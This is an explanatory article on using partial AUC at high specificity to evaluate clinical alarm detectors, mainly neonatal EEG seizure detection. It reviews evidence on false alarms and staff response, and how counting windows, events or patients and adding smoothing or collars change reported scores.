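# Partial AUC at High Specificity for Clinical Alarm Systems: How It Is Used, What It Says About False Alarms, and What It Hides

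## How a bedside alarm detector is scored

A bedside alarm detector is software that turns the signals from a monitored patient into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a set value. Some detect seizures, and others detect general deterioration on the ward. All of them miss some events and raise some alarms when nothing is wrong. Researchers usually summarize how well a detector avoids both mistakes with the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The partial AUC includes only the part of that area where the false positive rate is low. This range matters because staff who hear too many false alarms respond slowly or stop responding (alarm fatigue). The use of partial AUC is most fully documented in seizure detection in newborns, where it is called AUC90.

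The running example here also comes from newborns. Most of their seizures have no outward sign and show only on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. *Technical standards for recording and interpretation of neonatal electroencephalogram in clinical practice* describes a study of 51 full-term babies with encephalopathy (a general disturbance of brain function). Only 34% of the seizures on the EEG came with movements or other signs visible on video, and staff recognised the signs in 9%. Few hospitals have someone available day and night who can read a newborn's EEG, so there is interest in software that can.

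### From brain signal to score

Temko, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Performance assessment for EEG-based neonatal seizure detectors*, described one such detector, built in Cork. It cuts the EEG into eight-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and computes 55 features for each window. A classifier trained on recordings from other babies converts those features into a probability of seizure, which the software smooths over neighbouring windows to produce the score. If the score exceeds the threshold on any of the eight EEG channels, the detector flags the window as seizure.

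Anyone can change the threshold without changing the rest of the software. Lowering it makes the detector catch more seizures but also flag more harmless EEG, and raising it has the opposite effect.

Researchers score the detector on recordings in which specialists have marked where each seizure starts and stops. A flagged window inside a marked seizure is a true positive, and a flagged window outside one is a false positive. An unflagged window is a false negative if the baby was in seizure and a true negative if not. The specialists' marks are an imperfect substitute for the truth, because specialists do not always agree.

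Suppose the detector monitors one baby for just under 23 hours, divided for simplicity into 10,200 non-overlapping eight-second windows. The baby is in seizure for 200 of them, about 27 minutes. That leaves 50 seizure-free windows for every seizure window. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly the same ratio for a very large set of newborn recordings. The counts below are invented, but the row for a threshold of 0.4 has the sensitivity and specificity that Temko and colleagues measured at that setting.

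| Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 150 | 50 | 400 | 9,600 | 75% | 4% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 180 | 20 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 196 | 4 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 98% | 40% | 5% |

Sensitivity is the share of seizure windows that the detector flags. In the row for 0.4, that is 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of seizure-free windows that it does not flag, here 9,000 of 10,000, also 90%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 10%. Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use make up the operating point.

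Precision is how often the detector is right when it flags something, which is what a nurse would want to know. Here it is right 180 times out of 1,180, or 15%, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Precision is low because prevalence, the share of all windows that contain a seizure, is about 2% in this example. The detector wrongly flags 10% of quiet windows, and there are so many of them that it produces 1,000 false alarms alongside the 180 correct ones.

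Low prevalence is normal in monitoring. Daly, Lightbody and Temko (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of deep learning know-how and data*, tested detectors on 4,570 hours of unedited EEG from 78 newborns, of which 57.7 hours, or 1.3%, were seizure. Seizures were much more common in the 2011 study, where all 17 babies had them and they filled roughly 17% of the 268 hours. At that prevalence, the same 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would give a precision of about 65%. Precision measured on one set of recordings therefore doesn't apply to another set with a very different prevalence.

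Even with an excellent test, most positive results are false if the condition is rare enough. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) describes an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV screening test came back positive. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus at the time, so her chance of being infected, given the positive result, was around 4%.

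### The ROC curve

Each row of the table gives one point on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. The four thresholds give the points (1%, 50%), (4%, 75%), (10%, 90%) and (40%, 98%). A threshold above every score flags nothing, which adds a point at the bottom left corner, and a threshold below every score flags everything, which adds one at the top right. Connecting the six points with straight lines gives a rough ROC curve, which rises steeply at first and then runs nearly flat to the right-hand edge.

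A real detector produces thousands of different scores, so its curve has many more points. Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, shows how to draw the curve without choosing thresholds. The method sorts the cases from the highest score to the lowest, then goes through them in order, moving one step up for each true event and one step right for each non-event. In his example of ten events and ten non-events, a threshold of 0.65 flags six events and one non-event. Lowering it to 0.5 flags one more event and two more non-events.

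If a detector guesses at random, its ROC curve follows the diagonal, because it flags events and non-events at the same rate. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

Neither axis of the ROC curve shows prevalence. Using simulated annotations, Kljajic and colleagues held sensitivity and specificity at 90% and made seizures steadily rarer, from half of all samples to one for every 50 seizure-free samples. The AUC stayed at 0.9, while false positives rose from fewer than one per true positive to more than five.

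### What the full area means

The full AUC is the area under the entire curve. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example curve has a full AUC of 0.947.

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event window scores higher than a randomly chosen event-free window. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this meaning of the AUC to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, using CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems. A single reader had rated the scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Hanley and McNeil paired every abnormal scan with every normal one, which gave 2,958 pairs. They awarded one point for each pair in which the abnormal scan had the higher rating and half a point for each tie. The total was 2,642 points, or 0.893 per pair,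 which equals the area under the reader's ROC curve when straight lines join its points.

Flach's list of twenty contains 100 pairs of one event and one non-event, few enough to check by hand. The event has the higher score in 80 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how they are distributed.

The AUC is also the detector's average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, with each rate weighted equally. Flach points out that it equals the sensitivity one would expect after setting the threshold just above the score of a randomly chosen non-event.

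### Why the full area suits alarms badly

The AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates too high for a ward to use. At 40%, the detector in the example would wrongly flag nearly nine of the baby's 22 seizure-free hours. No ward would run it at that rate, let alone at 60% or 80%. Yet of the total area of 0.947, 0.876 (93%) comes from false positive rates above 10%. Romero-Brufau and colleagues make the same criticism of the AUC for early warning scores, which track hospital patients' vital signs to detect deterioration. They note that it includes cutoffs nobody will ever use because they produce too many false positives.

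The region below a 10% false positive rate is a tenth of the graph's width, so even a perfect detector has nine-tenths of its AUC outside that region. Performance within it can therefore change the full AUC by at most 0.1, but small changes there matter a great deal at the bedside. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that for a score with 99% sensitivity, where 2% of patient-days bring a deterioration, a drop in specificity from 99% to 96% halves precision, from about 66% to 33%.

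The second difficulty arises when two detectors' curves cross. Suppose the detector in the table, Detector A, has a rival, Detector B, tested on the same baby. At false positive rates of 1%, 4%, 10% and 40%, Detector A catches 100, 150, 180 and 196 of the 200 seizure windows, while Detector B catches 55, 130, 180 and 200. The curves cross at 10%, where Detector B overtakes Detector A. Both have a full AUC of 0.947.

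The two detectors would perform quite differently on a ward. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, each would wrongly flag about 13 minutes of EEG, but Detector A would catch nearly twice as much seizure activity as Detector B. Detector B's advantage is at false positive rates above 10%. This includes the last four seizure windows, which it catches at a 40% rate, along with those nine hours of false flags.

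Such ties occur in practice. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* cites two electrocardiogram measures that doctors use to assess a type of abnormal heart rhythm. Both had an AUC of 0.74, but one may do better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. Flach describes an extreme case in which a detector gives half of all events the highest scores of any window and the other half the lowest. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing, although with the right threshold it would catch half of all events with no false positives.

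When ROC curves cross, the less useful tool can also have the higher AUC. Romero-Brufau and colleagues drew up two sample early warning scores, Red with an AUC of 0.93 and Blue with 0.88. At the cutoff they examined, Red caught 85% of deteriorations but called staff to 16 patients a day for every 100 on the ward, and about one call in nine was justified. Blue caught 70%, with six calls a day per 100 patients, of which about one in three was justified. They judged Blue more manageable. One can disagree, since missing 15 percentage points more of the deteriorations matters, but the AUCs alone don't show this tradeoff between missed deteriorations and false alarms.

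### The partial area

The partial AUC is the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below a chosen limit. According to *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, analysts usually measure this area from zero to the highest false positive rate they consider acceptable.

The measure has several names. Daly and colleagues use AUC90 for the area where specificity is above 90%. They prefer it as a guide to clinical performance because a low number of false detections per hour matters in clinical use. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, a general machine learning paper, labels the same region ROC-AUC with a subscript of 0.1, for a false positive rate of at most 0.1.

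With the limit at 10%, the two detectors are no longer tied: Detector A has a partial area of 0.071 and Detector B has 0.062, out of a possible 0.1.

Daly and colleagues found that two real detectors ranked differently on full AUC and AUC90. They trained an older neural network design on 889 hours of newborn EEG and a newer one on only 112 hours, then tested both on the same 4,570 hours of recordings. A perfect detector scores 100% on either measure. The newer design had the higher full AUC, 96.3% to 95.4%, but the older one had the higher AUC90, 79.0% to 72.3%.

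## What false alarms do to staff response

Judging a bedside detector by AUC90 makes sense only if false alarms change what staff do. Researchers have counted monitor alarms for decades, but far fewer have measured how nurses respond to them, and their results are mixed.

### How often monitors alarm

Most alarm counts come from ordinary monitors, which alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a preset range. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from 49 preterm babies in a Nairobi newborn unit. The recordings came from pulse oximeters, sensors that measure pulse rate and blood oxygen. In 16,212 hours the oximeters raised 565,413 alarms for out-of-range readings, and the median baby had 12 visual and 9 audible alarms an hour.

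Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Masabo and colleagues infer from this that many were unnecessary, although nobody assessed them individually. The settings explain part of the total. The oximeters alarmed whenever blood oxygen rose above 96%, and these high readings caused 57% of the oxygen alarms. The study protocol asked staff to switch off that limit for babies not receiving extra oxygen, but they did not always do so.

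In emergency departments, most of the noise comes from technical alarms, which sound when the monitor loses its signal, for instance because an electrode has come loose. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 alarms over two months at three Swedish hospitals, or 17 to 18 per nurse per hour at the two larger ones. About 85% of the alarms were technical.

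Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) report the largest recent count in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. They counted nearly 13.5 million alarms in intensive care at the Charité hospital in Berlin between August 2019 and June 2021, even though only one unit had complete logs for the whole period.

The number of alarms depends heavily on what triggers them. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* followed 1,529 general ward patients using a single index of overall condition instead of separate limits for each vital sign. The index was at alarm level for 0.5% of monitored minutes, or about six minutes per patient per day.

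### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

Some alarms are false, for instance when a baby's movement disturbs the sensor. Others are true but need no action, as when a child's heart rate passes the limit for a few seconds and then settles. Many studies count both kinds together.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital, half of them in intensive care with heart or lung failure and half on a general ward. Reviewers used the video and the monitor's records to judge each alarm. They counted an alarm as needing action if staff treated the child or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have.

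| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for clinical conditions | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| False | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| True, no action needed | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| True, action needed | 12.9% | 1.0% |

In intensive care, most of the alarms that needed no action were true. On the ward, most were false, but the share varied by alarm type. Of the ward's 266 heart rate alarms, 87% were true and none needed action. These figures may not hold for average patients, because the team first approached nurses whose patients had alarm rates in the unit's top quarter.

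*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) includes 24 observational studies published up to 2015. The share of alarms that needed action ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, from 20% to 36% on adult wards, and from 3% to 13% in children's intensive care. It was 1% on the one children's ward. The review does not report false alarms separately, because the studies measured them in such different ways.

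More recent summaries report similar figures. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms needed action. Their own definition of an alarm that needs action is stricter than Bonafide's, since staff must intervene to counteract a physical deterioration, and examining the patient or repositioning a sensor does not count. Because definitions differ, percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

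Some of the most quoted figures refer only to false alarms. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* cites earlier findings that nearly 90% of arrhythmia alarms in intensive care are false. For newborns, *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration* cites more than 177 alarms a day from each heart monitor, over 95% of them false.

### Response times on the ward

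Researchers do not agree on what alarm fatigue is, so Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) set out to propose a common definition in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*. There is now a validated questionnaire on how much alarms stress staff and how they cope, but as of 2025, Klopfenstein and colleagues knew of no study that had used it to test a remedy. Most studies of behaviour measure response time instead.

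Bonafide and colleagues timed how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They grouped the alarms by how many useless alarms the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours. The table shows the observed median response time and the estimate from a statistical model, both in minutes.

| Useless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median | Intensive care: model | Ward: median | Ward: model |
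|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, responses clearly slowed as useless alarms accumulated. On the ward, the median response time was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the model's estimated response time rose because some responses in that group were very slow. A quarter of the alarms there went unanswered for 57.6 minutes or more, compared with 17.8 minutes in the group with the fewest alarms.

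This is weak evidence that useless alarms caused the delay. With only 36 nurses, the team could not adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be slow because she is busy, or because she has just checked the child and knows that nothing is wrong. Response time ended when the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window, whatever her reason for coming.

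Bonafide's group then ran a larger study that could adjust for such factors. In *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017) describe filming 100 children and 38 nurses on one medical unit for 551 hours. They recorded 11,745 alarms, about 21 an hour, of which only 50 needed action, or about one every 11 hours.

The earlier result did not hold up. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, which had an adjusted median of 10.4 minutes. Other things mattered a good deal:

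- Nurses reached the patient in 1.2 minutes when the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 if not.
- Nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes, against 10.6 for those with more than two.
- Nurses in their first year took 4.4 minutes, and more experienced nurses took 8.8.

The last difference could be a sign of fatigue that builds up over years. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) describes the study this way, and adds that nurses also slowed towards the end of the workday. But experienced nurses may also be better at recognising which alarms can wait. Bonafide's own explanation is that nurses quickly and intuitively estimate how likely an alarm is to mean a threat to life. If so, they are estimating something close to precision for each patient and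 type of alarm.

Paine and colleagues found only one other study that related alarm load to response time. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the top quarter for alarms and 45.4 seconds for those in the bottom quarter. The number of false alarms made no difference, so the delay may have come from the total number of alarms.

In the Swedish emergency departments, Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm the severe alarms and about 21 seconds longer to confirm the others. In interviews, some staff nonetheless described ignoring alarms, and one nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf. Johansson and colleagues could not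 distinguish true alarms from false ones, so their results don't show whether false alarms harm staff response more than true ones do.

### Response rates in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments give much clearer results, because the experimenter decides how many alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For most students, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were true. About 10% answered every alarm when 75% were true, or none when 25% were true.

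*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) varied an alarm system's precision while keeping the quality of its detector the same. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and the students decided whether to rework each one. For every student, the system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed, from about 5% in one group to about 82% in another, which raised precision from 10% to 90%.

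By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10% group responded to about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all.

The number of alarms cannot explain this, because the students who ignored the most alarms had heard fewer of them. At the rates Manzey and colleagues set, the 10% group received about 42 alarms for every 100 containers and the 90% group about 73.

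These students may not have been fatigued. The experimenters had shown them figures for the system's reliability. They gained two points for a correct response to the system and lost two for a wrong one, so when fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring them all was the best way to score. For a nurse, missing a dangerous event is far worse than walking to a bedside for nothing, so one would expect nurses to keep responding at much lower precision. On Bonafide's ward, nurses generally did come to the bedside eventually, although 99% of alarms needed no action.

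In a second experiment, students could check an alarm against the underlying data before deciding whether to respond, and they ignored far fewer alarms. The improvement held in a third experiment, where checking took more effort, but in a fourth it depended on how much other work the students had. A nurse can often check an oxygen alarm by looking at the baby but can seldom check a seizure alarm that way, because most newborn seizures show only on the EEG. Low precision may therefore reduce trust in a seizure detector more than in an ordinary monitor.

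### Harm to patients, and whether fewer alarms prevent it

The best-known figures on harm come from the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals. *Call for Decision Support for Electrocardiographic Alarm Administration* cites the Commission's list of 98 alarm-related accidents over three years, 80 of them fatal. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. Hospitals report such accidents voluntarily, so the list cannot show how common they are. It also cannot show how many of the patients who died would have lived with fewer false alarms.

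*Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* reports a survey of 92 nurses and nursing technicians in São Paulo. Seventeen had experienced an adverse event connected with an alarm, and 69 thought that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response.

Trials of ways to reduce alarms would be stronger evidence, but most measure alarms rather than patients' health. Paine and colleagues found eight such studies, all in single hospitals. In a randomized trial among patients recovering from anaesthesia, lowering the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. It also led to significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen, which a count of alarms alone would have missed.

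The most encouraging result in that review came from a ward where emergency rescues and transfers to intensive care fell. The hospital had widened its alarm limits and added a delay before alarms sounded, but it had also started monitoring every patient continuously, so the improvement may have come from the extra monitoring.

Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, came closer to measuring a change in behaviour. In a 56-bed intensive care unit, they installed software that helped nurses fit alarm limits to each patient. Afterwards, fewer nurses reported that someone had ignored an important alarm. This was a before-and-after comparison of nurses' own reports, and two of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes the software.

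Response can also improve without any change to the alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms intensive care nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received written guidance.

*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work published from 2019 to 2025 and found that some measures reduced noise or alarms. It found little direct evidence on whether staff then watched patients more effectively or whether the improvements lasted. Klopfenstein and colleagues state that it is unknown whether fewer useless alarms, or higher precision, would reduce alarm fatigue. Cutting false alarms plausibly makes patients safer, but nobody has demonstrated it.

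### What US accreditation requires

Without waiting for that evidence, the Joint Commission made alarm safety a National Patient Safety Goal in 2013 and gave hospitals until 2016 to adopt policies. In January 2026, National Performance Goals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals. According to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025), the change brought no new requirements.

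The Joint Commission's alarm rule, now numbered NPG.01.05.01 in its *National Performance Goals* (2025), first requires a hospital to identify its most important alarm signals. In choosing them, the hospital must consider the views of clinical staff, the risk to patients if an alarm fails or nobody attends to it, its own incident record and published guidance. It must also consider whether particular signals are needed or "unnecessarily contribute to alarm noise and alarm fatigue". The rule then requires written policies on how staff set, check and respond to these alarms, including who may change a limit or turn an alarm off.

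The rule sets no maximum number of alarms, no minimum precision and no response time, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine how specific a detector must be.

### Does only high specificity matter?

The claim that staff ignore detectors with too many false alarms is plausible, with good support from laboratory studies and mixed support from wards. But specificity does not determine how many alarms staff hear or how many of those are true, so the claim does not justify the conclusion evaluators often draw from it, that only performance at high specificity matters.

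*From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, a 2026 paper on a wearable heart monitor, cites alarm fatigue as a reason to keep false positive rates below 10% to 15%. Its detector achieves 4.7%, but a person's heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so the paper estimates that the detector would raise some 4,700 false alarms daily. Sounding the alarm only after five abnormal beats in a row would bring this below 500, which is still a lot for one patient.

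Manzey's students all worked with a system that had the same sensitivity and specificity, but as its precision varied, their responses ranged from ignoring most alarms to answering nearly all of them. Responses to a seizure detector could vary in the same way, because seizures are far more common in some groups of newborns than in others.

True alarms that need no action are also a problem, because specificity does not count them as errors. If an engineer removed every false alarm from Bonafide's ward without losing any true ones, specificity would be perfect, but only 2.6% of the remaining alarms would need action. In intensive care, 17% would. A seizure detector would have the same problem to the extent that it found brief seizures that staff would not treat.

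High specificity is still worth having, because for a given detector and group of patients it means fewer false alarms and usually higher precision. But the behavioural studies do not justify a cutoff at 90% specificity. The changes in behaviour they report occur at particular levels of precision. Manzey's students became much more responsive between 50% and 70% precision, and an earlier experiment cited in the same paper found slow responses at 25% but quick ones from 39% upwards. For the baby in the first section's example, a specificity of 90% gives a precision of only 15%. Detector A reaches 50% precision at a specificity of 99%, so most of the range that AUC90 covers consists of settings at which students in these experiments ignored many of the alarms.

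## Deciding what counts as one test: windows, alarm events or patients

In the first section's example, each window counted as one test. An evaluator can instead count each alarm event or each patient. At the same threshold, one sepsis detector described below has a specificity of 97% if each hour counts as a test and 80% if each patient does.

### Ninety false windows an hour

The Cork seizure detector starts a new eight-second window every four seconds, so it makes 900 decisions an hour. In an hour without seizures, a specificity of 90% means 90 false windows. If every tenth window is false, staff get 90 brief alarms, one every 40 seconds. If the false windows all come in a row, staff get one alarm of about six minutes.

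The partial AUC is the same in both cases because rearranging the windows in time does not change their ranking by score. At the lower limit of the AUC90 range, a quiet hour can therefore contain anywhere from one to 90 false alarms.

In practice, false-positive windows tend to cluster because neighbouring windows share half their signal. At 90% specificity, Temko and colleagues measured one false alarm an hour, lasting 2.7 minutes on average. This rate depends heavily on how the software processes the scores before it raises an alarm.

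### Counting alarm events

To score alarm events, an evaluator joins consecutive flagged windows into one event. A seizure usually counts as detected if an alarm event overlaps it, however briefly, and an alarm event that overlaps no seizure counts as a false alarm. This gives the share of seizures detected and the number of false alarms per hour, which are easier to relate to a nurse's shift than percentages of windows.

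Counting alarm events doesn't give a specificity without a further assumption, because specificity requires a count of true negatives, and a quiet hour contains no definite number of alarms that correctly didn't sound. The *SzCORE framework for validation of epileptic seizure detection algorithms*, from the Swiss university EPFL, leaves specificity out partly for this reason. It also rejects specificity for windows, because quiet windows outnumber seizure windows so heavily that the figure is extremely high and has little clinical relevance.

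Borowski, Siebig and colleagues (2011) had the same difficulty with ordinary monitors in *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems*. They tested two filters that smooth a patient's vital signs before the monitor compares them with its alarm limits. A physician had judged every alarm that sounded in 1,246 hours of recordings, but not the periods without alarms, so nobody knew how often the monitor was correctly silent. The team therefore reported the share of false alarms that the filters removed, which was between a quarter and a third, with at least 95% of true alarms kept.

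An evaluator can still draw a curve from event counts by putting false alarms per hour on the horizontal axis. *CMEpiNet*, which describes a 2026 seizure detector, reports the area under such a curve. False alarms per hour have no natural maximum, so the evaluator has to choose an upper limit for the area. Temko and colleagues suggested three false alarms per hour.

Window and event scores can disagree about which detector is better. Shah, Golmohammadi and colleagues (2019), in *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events*, scored five seizure detectors both ways on recordings from 50 hospital patients. They computed a specificity for events, which requires a rule for dividing quiet EEG into events. The table shows three of the detectors, whose names abbreviate the machine learning methods they combine.

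| Detector | Specificity, windows | Specificity, events | Sensitivity, windows | Sensitivity, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMM/SdA | 98.2% | 73.4% | 20.7% | 35.4% |
| CNN/MLP | 91.6% | 76.8% | 65.0% | 39.1% |
| CNN/LSTM | 99.8% | 96.9% | 9.8% | 30.8% |

Of the five systems, HMM/SdA had the second-highest specificity when scored by window and the lowest when scored by event. CNN/MLP flagged nearly seven times as much seizure time as CNN/LSTM but detected only about a quarter more seizures.

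One reason for such differences is that window scoring gives long seizures more weight, while event scoring counts each seizure once. The seizures in the Cork recordings lasted from ten seconds to 37 minutes, so in window scoring the longest counted more than 200 times as much as the shortest. For one baby, at a threshold that gave one false alarm every two hours, the detector found 63% of the seizures but only 30% of the seizure time.

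Kljajic and colleagues point out that babies who spend more time in seizure tend to have worse developmental outcomes, which is a reason to count windows when measuring sensitivity. For false alarms, the number of events better reflects the work staff have to do. *SzCORE* (2024), the paper behind the EPFL rules, recommends reporting both window and event scores. So do Kljajic and colleagues, who also ask researchers to state exactly how they matched alarms to seizures and processed the detector's output.

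### Smoothing and collars

Temko and colleagues measured how much that processing matters. They used 268 hours of recordings from 17 full-term babies with brain injury caused by a lack of oxygen. Two specialists marked 705 seizures in the recordings, with an average length of just under four minutes. The researchers trained the classifier on 16 babies and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every baby.

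Before applying the alarm threshold, the software replaces the classifier's seizure probability for each window with a moving average over neighbouring windows. This removes isolated spikes and fills short dips in the middle of a seizure. After applying the threshold, the software adds a "collar" that extends every detection by a fixed time on both sides, because the beginning and end of a seizure are hard to recognise.

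| Processing | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| Collar only | 93.3% |
| Filter only (25 windows) | 95.5% |
| Filter (15 windows) and collar (40 seconds) | 96.3% |

The two steps together closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between 86.5% and a perfect score, with the same classifier features and training method in every row. Much of the collar's effect comes from undoing a side effect of the filter. A 15-window filter averages over seven windows, or 28 seconds, on either side, and the first 28 seconds of the collar extend the detection back over that stretch. Only the remaining 12 seconds make up for seizure activity that the classifier missed at the edges.

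Temko and colleagues chose the filter and collar that gave the highest AUC on these same 17 babies, so 96.3% is probably a little optimistic. The effect is probably small, because filters of 5 to 15 windows performed almost equally well with a collar of around 40 seconds.

### Improving event counts by lengthening alarms

The researchers then compared three collars, using the 15-window filter throughout. For each collar, they set the threshold so that the detector raised one false alarm an hour.

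| | No collar | 40 seconds | About 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Seizures detected | about 83% | 89% | about 98% |
| Average length of a false alarm | 0.7 min | 2.7 min | about 12 min |
| Sensitivity, windows | about 65% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Specificity, windows | almost 100% | 90% | 53% |

The widest collar clearly gives the best event-level results, detecting 98% of seizures with one false alarm an hour. But its specificity is only 0.53, which means the detector wrongly flags nearly half of all seizure-free EEG.

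The wide collar achieves this by merging alarms. Several short false alarms become one long one, and others join onto a real seizure, where event scoring no longer counts them as false. The evaluator can then lower the threshold and catch more seizures while the count stays at one false alarm an hour. Seizures filled about 17% of these recordings, so a specificity of 0.53 means roughly 23 minutes of wrongly flagged EEG per hour. About 12 of those minutes come from the one counted false alarm, and the other 11 or so adjoin detected seizures.

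Temko and colleagues concluded that a wider collar can make event scores arbitrarily good. Kljajic and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a detector that alarms continuously would detect every seizure and might produce only one false alarm, however long the recording.

Window scoring doesn't reward this. The widest collar had the lowest full AUC of the three, and its 53% specificity is far outside the range that AUC90 covers. This is a good reason to report AUC90 or another window-based measure even when the number of alarms matters most to staff.

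The 2011 study's remedy was to report the mean duration of a false detection alongside the event counts. Suppose two detectors both find 90% of seizures. One raises a single false alarm an hour, lasting 20 minutes, and the other raises two, lasting one minute each. The first has the better false alarm rate, but a clinician using it would spend about 33% of the time checking the EEG in vain, compared with 3% for the second. Mean duration should not replace the count, because even a short alarm interrupts a nurse.

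The EPFL rules instead split any event longer than five minutes, so an hour of continuous alarm counts as 12 events. They also merge events less than 90 seconds apart and count an alarm as correct if it falls within 30 seconds before a seizure or 60 seconds after it. Under these rules, the 90 brief alarms in the opening example would merge into one alarm of about an hour and then split into 12, while the single six-minute alarm would count as two. A published number of false alarms per hour is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rules used to count them.

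### Alert rules and counting patients

Many detectors raise an alarm only after the score has been high several times. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025), for example, accepts a detection only when at least eight of ten consecutive segments are positive.

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such a rule on patients. Every hour, SepsisAI estimates the probability that an intensive care patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It issues a warning whenever the probability passes 0.5, and an alert after three warnings within five hours. The test set had 864 patients, half of whom developed sepsis. Each patient counted once, according to whether the software had issued a warning or an alert. The patient numbers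 below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Warnings | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 402 of 432 | 381 of 432 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 86 of 432 | 14 of 432 |
| Sensitivity | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| Specificity | 80.1% | 96.8% |
| Median time before onset | 6 hours | 4 hours |

With the rule, 72 fewer patients had a false alarm, but the software missed 21 more patients with sepsis and typically gave two hours less notice.

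The paper's headline "false-alarm ratio" for alerts is 3.18%, but its own formula, the share of alerts that are false, gives about 3.5%. More importantly, half the patients in the test set had sepsis. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the share of patients with sepsis to 7.2%, as in their full data, precision was 70%, so 30% of alerts were false.

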